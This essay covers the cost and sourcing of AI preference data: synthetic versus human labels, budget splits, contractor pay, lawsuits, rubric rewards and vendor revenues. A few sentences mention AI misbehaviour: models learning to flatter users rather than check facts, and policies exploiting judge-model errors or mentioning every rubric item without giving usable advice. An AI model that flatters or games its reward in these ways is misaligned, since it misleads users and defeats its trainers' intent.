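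To make a synthetic comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model either played an invented person asking for help or wrote a Reddit-style post. It then wrote two candidate answers or summaries. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compared the two 32 times in random order, and the majority result became the label. Each finished pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries.

Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67, or about 0.03 cents per vote. That is roughly a ninetieth of the price of one GPT-4 question in the Google estimate three years earlier, though the judge was also a much smaller model.

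With human comparisons priced at $1.30, the same money bought very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers measured each trained model's win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred its response to a reference response. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first $200 to $400 of spending, then stopped helping. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. All the synthetic data came from one small writer model and one judge, so more of it probably added little that was new.

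Human data brought almost no improvement up to $1,000. On helpfulness, it overtook the best synthetic result at $13,000 for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The experiment tested no budget between $1,000 and $13,000 on that task, so human data may have caught up well below $13,000. On summaries, it never caught up. Llama's best win rate there was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, then rose to 53% after 12,000.

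Splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic comparisons didn't combine their strengths. For helpfulness, a human comparison cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending 90% of the budget on people would still buy 14 synthetic comparisons for each human one. The researchers therefore spent 95% to 99% on people. With these splits, Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56%, lower than with either source alone. The Google researchers had also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones.

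However, both teams simply pooled the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a small set of carefully checked human labels to guide the models that labeled the rest, which seems a better use of expensive labels.

### Does the human price matter?

The price of $1.30 comes from a project with a different purpose. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-teaming behind Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Most of the labelers worked through Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. Each turn gave one comparison, so a comparison in a four-turn conversation would cost 38 to 48 cents, including the time spent writing the message. The $1.30 is close to the price of a whole conversation.

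This error would not change the main result. On helpfulness, it took 10,000 human comparisons to match $200 to $400 of synthetic data, so human comparisons would have to cost 2 to 4 cents each to compete. At the US minimum wage, 4 cents pays for 20 seconds of work, which was enough time to compare two Atari clips but not two long answers. The researchers varied the price per comparison from $1.00 to $1.60 and saw the same pattern.

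### Who wrote the answers

A more serious problem is that the two kinds of data differ in who wrote the responses, as well as in who labeled them. Supervised fine-tuning used the winning response in each pair, so the trained models also learned to imitate its writer. A recent open model wrote the responses in the synthetic data. The human-labeled summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project and were written by Reddit users and the models of that time.

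This may explain the result for summaries better than the price does. A few hundred dollars bought roughly as many synthetic pairs as there were human pairs in the largest test, and training on the synthetic pairs still gave better results. On helpfulness, human data did catch up when it came from HelpSteer3, in which instructed labelers had compared responses from recent assistants. Training on comparisons inferred from Reddit votes made every model worse than it was before. To isolate the value of a human label, humans and models would need to label the same responses. They did so in the Google experiment, and the two kinds of label were about equally good.

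### A model marks the test

The judge in the final test was also a model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. If models share preferences that people don't, such a judge will overrate policies trained on another model's choices. The two researchers checked the judge by labeling 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the check would detect a bad judge but not a moderate bias.

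The usual bias toward longer responses can't explain this result, because the models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter ones. Their summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. The judge's instructions may have favored shorter summaries, since they required a summary to be brief and cleanly formatted before its content counted.

The experiment gives good evidence that a small team with a few hundred dollars should start with synthetic data. It gives weaker evidence about what people would prefer, and none about larger models, because all the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

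### What people still supply

The price of one or two cents covers only running the models. A model can judge responses that cheaply because a company has already spent heavily on pretraining it and teaching it to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The method in *Constitutional AI* still depended on human comparisons, which were used to train both the model that rewrote harmful answers and the final reward model.

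Some of the models used for labeling had not been trained on human comparisons themselves. The PaLM 2 models that labeled summaries for Google had been tuned to follow instructions but had never gone through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic usually used a base model given a few examples. Anthropic's researchers expected that helpfulness, too, could eventually be taught without human labels. People would still have to write the criterion and decide whether the result was good. Anthropic collected more than 18,000 human comparisons just to evaluate its models.

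A policy can exploit the errors of a model that judges its responses, just as it can exploit a human judge's errors. One model that labels a whole dataset also applies the same bias to every pair, whereas a varied group of labelers would at least disagree. The Google researchers warn that a policy trained on such labels may amplify the bias, and they recommend trained human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment. Anthropic's researchers add that when fewer people read a model's responses during training, a company may release it with faults nobody has seen.

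Despite these limits, AI feedback is used for more than comparisons. Lambert describes how the same judging models were later used for evaluation and then for rewards based on rubrics, which extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

In 2023 some researchers thought that a few good demonstrations might make comparisons unnecessary. *LIMA* fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no comparisons. The model's responses were preferred to those of Alpaca 65B, which had been trained on 52 times as many examples, and by a smaller margin to those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO.

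GPT-4 and Claude generally did better than LIMA, though, and LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. The result shows that a strong base model needs few examples to become a passable assistant. Because the systems in the test had different base models, the result can't rule out a benefit from comparisons. LIMA also needed few labels because it started from a large model, which most teams could not have trained.

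Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested how to divide a training data budget between demonstrations and comparisons. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and several smaller models more than 1,000 times, on summaries, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none were demonstrations and the rest were comparisons for DPO.

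With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, a larger share of comparisons worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

Dropping demonstrations altogether hurt results, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, and DPO, which measures every change from the starting model, did not teach it to write out the steps in the required format. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations before DPO raised results on such tests by 15% to 20%.

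The advice holds for a range of prices. When GPT-4o produced the data, a demonstration cost 0.23 cents and a comparison 0.11 cents. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated other prices, with demonstrations costing from a fifth as much as comparisons to ten times as much. After a small initial set of demonstrations, comparisons were the better buy unless demonstrations were much cheaper.

This comes close to the test that OpenAI could not afford in 2020, of whether labelers should write demonstrations or compare outputs. For summaries, however, the new study has the same flaw as the old one, because it again used demonstrations that Reddit users had written for free and comparisons from OpenAI's trained labelers. The results for mathematics and instruction following are more convincing, because models produced both kinds of data.

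### The exact split matters little

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, asked how precisely the annotation budget has to be divided between SFT and RL. They tested the same five splits on models with up to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO as well as DPO, and looked for every split that scored within a set percentage of the best.

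For models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, 55% to 75% of all possible splits scored within 10% of the best on most tasks. Splits that worked well for a small model usually worked well for a larger one too. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest trying the five splits on the smallest model in a family and choosing the middle of the range that scores well. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this choice came within 5% of the larger model's best score in 94.3% of cases.

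A tolerance of 5% or 10% is large compared with the difference between DPO and PPO, which is about one point. The range widens with model size partly because larger models score higher, so 10% of the best score covers more points.

The procedure saves computation, which costs less than annotation. Wang and colleagues put the training cost at 0.002 to 0.03 cents per example for models of up to 8 billion parameters, against 50 cents to a dollar for a human label. But to try every split at the full budget, a team needs enough demonstrations for a run that uses only demonstrations and enough comparisons for a run that uses only comparisons. If a demonstration costs the same as a comparison, that is twice the data the team meant to buy. The team could run the trials on synthetic data and then pay people to produce data for the chosen split, but the experiments do not test whether a good split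 for synthetic data is also good for human data.

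## 2022–2026: Who labels, what they are paid and what laboratories now buy

Laboratories generally contract with vendors that recruit labelers, manage their work and usually pay them by the hour. They rarely buy labels individually, although researchers may price a label at 50 cents or a dollar in an experiment. OpenAI found some of InstructGPT's 40 labelers through one vendor, Scale AI. Projects today can involve thousands of people, many of whom no longer compare responses.

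### Laboratory, vendor and contractor

*Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) describes how the main vendors entered the business. Scale AI first sold labels for self-driving cars, such as boxes drawn around stop signs, and later supplied many of the human ratings for chatbots. Surge AI became the other large supplier by recruiting more selectively. Mercor started in 2023 as a staffing agency. In early 2024 Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers, and when they complained of missing pay, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to sell directly to the laboratories.

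Laboratories use several vendors at once and switch easily. When Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, rival laboratories moved work elsewhere. Demand tripled overnight at Handshake, a student jobs site that had just begun selling training data.

The work starts and stops. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 contractors for *You Could Be Next* and describes the usual pattern. A laboratory finds, for example, that its model is weak at chemistry, so it asks a vendor for chemists. They produce a batch of data, and the job pauses while the laboratory trains on it and measures the effect. The laboratory may then ask for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the price the vendor quoted no longer covers them, so the vendor cuts pay or gives people less time.

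Contractors usually know the laboratory only as "the client", and their agreements forbid them to name it if they find out. Matthew McMullen, an executive in the industry, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down, because contractors who can't describe their experience can't ask the next vendor to pay for it.

### The Kenyan workers in TIME's report

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that workers in Kenya had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour on a project for OpenAI. They worked for the outsourcing company Sama and were not the people who ranked InstructGPT's responses. They read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech and marked what kind of harm each contained. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter that would detect such text in training data and in what ChatGPT wrote.

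Other contractors ranked InstructGPT's responses, so the Kenyan wage cannot be used to estimate what the rankings cost. The wage still belongs in an account of how ChatGPT affected the people who worked on it, since the Kenyan workers told Perrigo that the reading had left them mentally scarred.

### Pay and conditions

Reported pay varies about a hundredfold. The table includes the rates Scale promised, according to a lawsuit covered in New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), and the highest pay in the market, as described in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

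| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Marking harmful text in Kenya | $1.32 to $2 | TIME |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, through Mercor | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |
| Tasks on Scale's Outlier platform, as promised | $25 to $40 | New England Biz Law Update |
| Tasks on Surge's platform | About $30 | Dzieza and Field |
| Copywriting for Mercor, as advertised | $45 and up | Dzieza |
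| Specialist work, at the top of the market | $150 and up | Bianet |

An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours are uncertain. Contractors told Dzieza that they stopped whatever they were doing when a message announced new tasks, because the tasks could run out within hours. Mercor ended the video-tagging project in November 2025, removing about 5,000 people from its chat channels, and then offered them the same work at a rate 24% lower, which was below the minimum wage in California and several other states. Surge's contractors sometimes learn that they have lost the job only when they log in and find no tasks.

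Mercor uses monitoring software to track workers' time to the second and can deduct minutes the software counts as unproductive. Some workers therefore switched the software off and worked unpaid to meet their targets. A Mercor spokesperson replied that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

Nearly every Mercor contractor whom Dzieza interviewed described the same sequence of rising demands, shorter deadlines and falling pay. Some people do well, including a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month. Contractors who speak to a reporter are not a random sample, and neither were the 19 contented labelers who answered OpenAI's survey.

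This affects the data too. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail at, and her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring and asked two chatbots for help, which the vendors forbid. A laboratory that pays for human expertise may therefore be getting some AI feedback instead.

### The lawsuits

Most of the lawsuits concern whether these workers are employees. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, filed a proposed class action in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), he accused the company of underpaying its workers, misclassifying them as independent contractors, and giving them too little time to write safe responses to questions about self-harm and violence.

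California presumes that a worker is an employee, entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, breaks and reimbursement of work expenses. To classify the worker as a contractor instead, a company has to prove three things: that it does not control how the person works, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. Scale would have had trouble proving the second, since its business is selling labeled data.

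The court never ruled on that question. The employment law firm King & Siegel reports in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that Scale settled for $12.5 million while denying liability, and that the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale but dropped the matter in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*.

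Mercor now faces similar claims in a suit filed in Texas in May 2026, which alleges that it misclassified more than 30,000 workers (Koo 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A month later, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). A separate suit concerns a data breach. The data at risk included recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots from the monitoring software, according to *Mercor Data Breach* by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the suit.

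If courts decide that contractors are employees, vendors would have to pay for overtime and breaks, and human data would become more expensive.

### From choosing replies to writing criteria

Until about 2024, chatbot work mostly meant writing sample responses and judging those a model produced. Laboratories then found that judgments alone taught models too little, partly because models learned to flatter users more easily than to check facts. Hiring experts as judges helped less than laboratories had hoped. Dzieza and Field report that the resulting answers often sounded more expert but were still too unreliable to use.

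In programming and mathematics, a computer can assign the reward instead of a person. It runs a program against a set of tests, or compares a final answer with the known one, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, however confident the response sounds. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 showed how far models could improve with such rewards. People still have to supply the problems, answers and tests, but they don't have to judge each response. A program can also pass weak tests and still be wrong.

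Few other kinds of work have an answer key; no test can establish that a legal brief is good, for example. Laboratories have therefore paid lawyers, consultants, doctors and many others to write a rubric for each task, listing what a good response must contain.

In one Mercor project that Dzieza describes, hundreds of people invented requests, wrote the ideal response to each, and listed the criteria that defined that response. Other contractors check these lists, called rubrics, score responses against them, or write out the reasoning that leads to the ideal response. Teams of professionals also spend days inventing a company, with emails, meeting notes and financial forecasts, so that another team can set tasks inside it. Vendors also sell working imitations of business software. A model practices a job by clicking through the software, and a program or rubric scores the result.

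Laboratories often want only tasks that their current model fails, because a policy learns nothing from GRPO when every response gets full marks. As models improve, such tasks get harder to find. A linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week struggled to submit even one by late 2025, and then the project ended.

### One rubric turned into a reward

OpenAI has published rubrics of this kind in a medical benchmark with nearly 50,000 criteria. One request concerns an unresponsive neighbor. The response earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for 16 other things. A shorter version, with invented points and three invented responses, shows how the reward works:

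| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services at once | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says to check for breathing and a pulse | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains how to start CPR | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| Says to find a defibrillator | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Suggests giving the neighbor water | −6 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | | 26 | 18 | 8 |
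| Reward (total divided by 30) | | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

A language model reads each response and decides whether it meets each criterion. A program adds up the points and divides by 30, the highest possible total. The result replaces the reward model's score. The average reward is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so GRPO gives A, B and C advantages of about 1.18, 0.09 and −1.27. Training makes A much more likely, barely changes the likelihood of B and makes C less likely.

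Suppose C is also the longest and most sympathetic of the three. A hurried labeler with no medical training might well prefer it to B, and a reward model would learn from that choice. The rubric gives no points for sympathy or length, and it deducts six for advice that could choke an unconscious person. It also gives partial credit, so a policy can learn from a task it never completes perfectly.

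The method can still fail, because the model that checks the criteria can be wrong, and a policy can learn to mention every item on a list without giving usable advice. Someone also has to choose the weights, such as counting CPR twice as much as a defibrillator. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning relies on a single reward and works poorly when several conflicting values have to coexist. That objection applies to rubrics as much as to reward models, because both produce a single score.

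Comparisons also worked better than rubric scores in *JudgmentBench*, but lawyers applied those rubrics. A model checking narrow yes-or-no criteria may be more consistent than a tired lawyer.

Rubrics take much more labor than comparisons. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that one rubric can easily take 10 hours or more, and industry insiders said that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands for a single training run. At 10 hours each, 10,000 rubrics would take 100,000 hours, about 12 times the estimate for all of InstructGPT's rankings. At $45 an hour, the contractors' pay alone would be $4.5 million for 10,000 rubrics and $45 million for 100,000.

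### What the vendors earn

In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported from Mercor's financial documents that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. Makers of large AI models supplied about 91% of the half-year revenue, and Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

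Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology site that summarized the report. That would be some $410 million for the half year. Mercor says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, so the average is roughly $525 a week per person, equivalent to 25 hours at $21 or about 12 hours at $45. The share paid to contractors is much higher than in the Kenyan project, for which OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour worked. The share at Mercor may fall, since the company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% by 2030.

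Much larger figures for Mercor also circulate because companies often quote annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a company growing this fast, that figure exceeds what customers paid over the previous year. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was $760 million at the end of 2025, more than twice its revenue for that year, and $3 billion at the end of October 2026.

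| Vendor | Period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Reported |
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Reported |
| Scale AI | 2025 | $2 billion | Company's reported expectation |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $361 million | Implied by reported growth |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | From financial documents |
| Handshake, AI training only | November 2025 | $150 million | Annualized |
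| Handshake, AI training only | 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Annualized |

The last figure comes from Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

Estimates of spending across the industry differ. Investors and insiders told Dzieza and Field that laboratories were spending over $10 billion on training data in 2025. In a later post, *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue puts spending at all vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding laboratories' in-house work. If the market is growing, the later figure should be larger, so either at least one estimate is far off or they cover different things. The revenues in the table fit the lower estimate better.

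The figures in the table do not measure spending on comparisons, because no vendor listed reports preference data separately. Vendors also sell rubrics, practice software, recorded speech, descriptions of video clips and tests of finished models. Scale also sells software and works for governments. Laboratories still buy preference data, and Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, says that demand for older kinds of data keeps growing alongside demand for newer ones.

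### Does human data cost more than computing?

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and the University of Illinois computer scientist Daniel Kang, adds up the estimated 2024 revenues of data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

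The revenue in this ratio includes everything the vendors sold in the year, to any customer, whether or not the models succeeded. The computing cost covers only the final training runs of six models and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centers. Scale and Surge alone took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, so the ratio implies a computing cost of only around $600 million for all six models.

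Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute much of the growth in labeling costs to Mercor. The 88-fold figure can't describe total spending. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was only $34.6 million at the end of 2024. And if all the vendors' combined revenue had grown 88-fold to $1.9 billion, it would have been about $21 million the year before, which is close to Lambert's estimate for the Llama 2 project alone. The figure is probably an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a tiny company counts as much as a large one.

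Two smaller cases in the same post avoid the mismatch by looking at single models:

| Model | Training examples | Assumed price of each | Human data | Computing | Price at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $100 | $14 million | $500,000 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $100 | $60,000 | $360 | $0.60 |

The price of $100 is a guess, and it assumes that a person produced every example. The guess hardly matters for SkyRL-SQL, which learned to write database queries, because an expert would charge more than the 60 cents in the last column to write and check a query. The computing costs exclude pretraining, however, because both projects started from existing models. Human data easily costs more than the last stage of training, as it did in the estimates for InstructGPT and Olmo 3.

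MiniMax is also unrepresentative of frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more.

The claim does not hold for whole computing budgets. The same research group earlier estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, as much as Depue thinks the entire industry now pays data vendors in a year. The group also estimated that only a minority of OpenAI's research computing went to the final runs of released models. Depue expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, but to be a fraction of computing budgets that total trillions of dollars.

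The claim may still hold in 2026 if computing costs include only final training runs. At $7 billion for data, a ratio of 3.1 would require the year's leading runs to have cost about $2.3 billion together, but laboratories rarely publish what these runs cost. Zhu and Kang expected computing costs to grow more slowly than data costs. Palazzolo provides some evidence against this in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reporting that xAI used 10 times as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

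Kang's estimate, which concerns what laboratories actually pay, is sometimes confused with a different argument by Kandpal and Raffel (2025). They estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch, and concluded that this should be the most expensive part of making a model. Laboratories mostly got that text, which includes books, web pages and code, for free, and Kandpal and Raffel argue that the people who wrote it deserve payment.

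### What laboratories disclose

Model documentation contains little that would settle these questions. OpenAI and Meta did publish how much data they collected for InstructGPT and Llama 2. The Allen Institute releases the training data for its Olmo models, but many of the comparisons in it came from models rather than people.

The companies with the strongest models have published much less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, lists data-labeling services and paid contractors among its sources. It adds that workers on outside platforms help through "preference selection", and that Anthropic uses only platforms committed to fair pay. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions information from "human trainers". Neither document gives the number of comparisons or labelers, the labelers' pay or agreement rate, or the names of the vendors. Neither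 states how much of the preference data came from people and how much from models.

A company that reports its computing costs may still leave out labor, as MiniMax did for M1. Zhu and Kang recommend that organizations tracking the computing behind frontier models also track the cost of human data.
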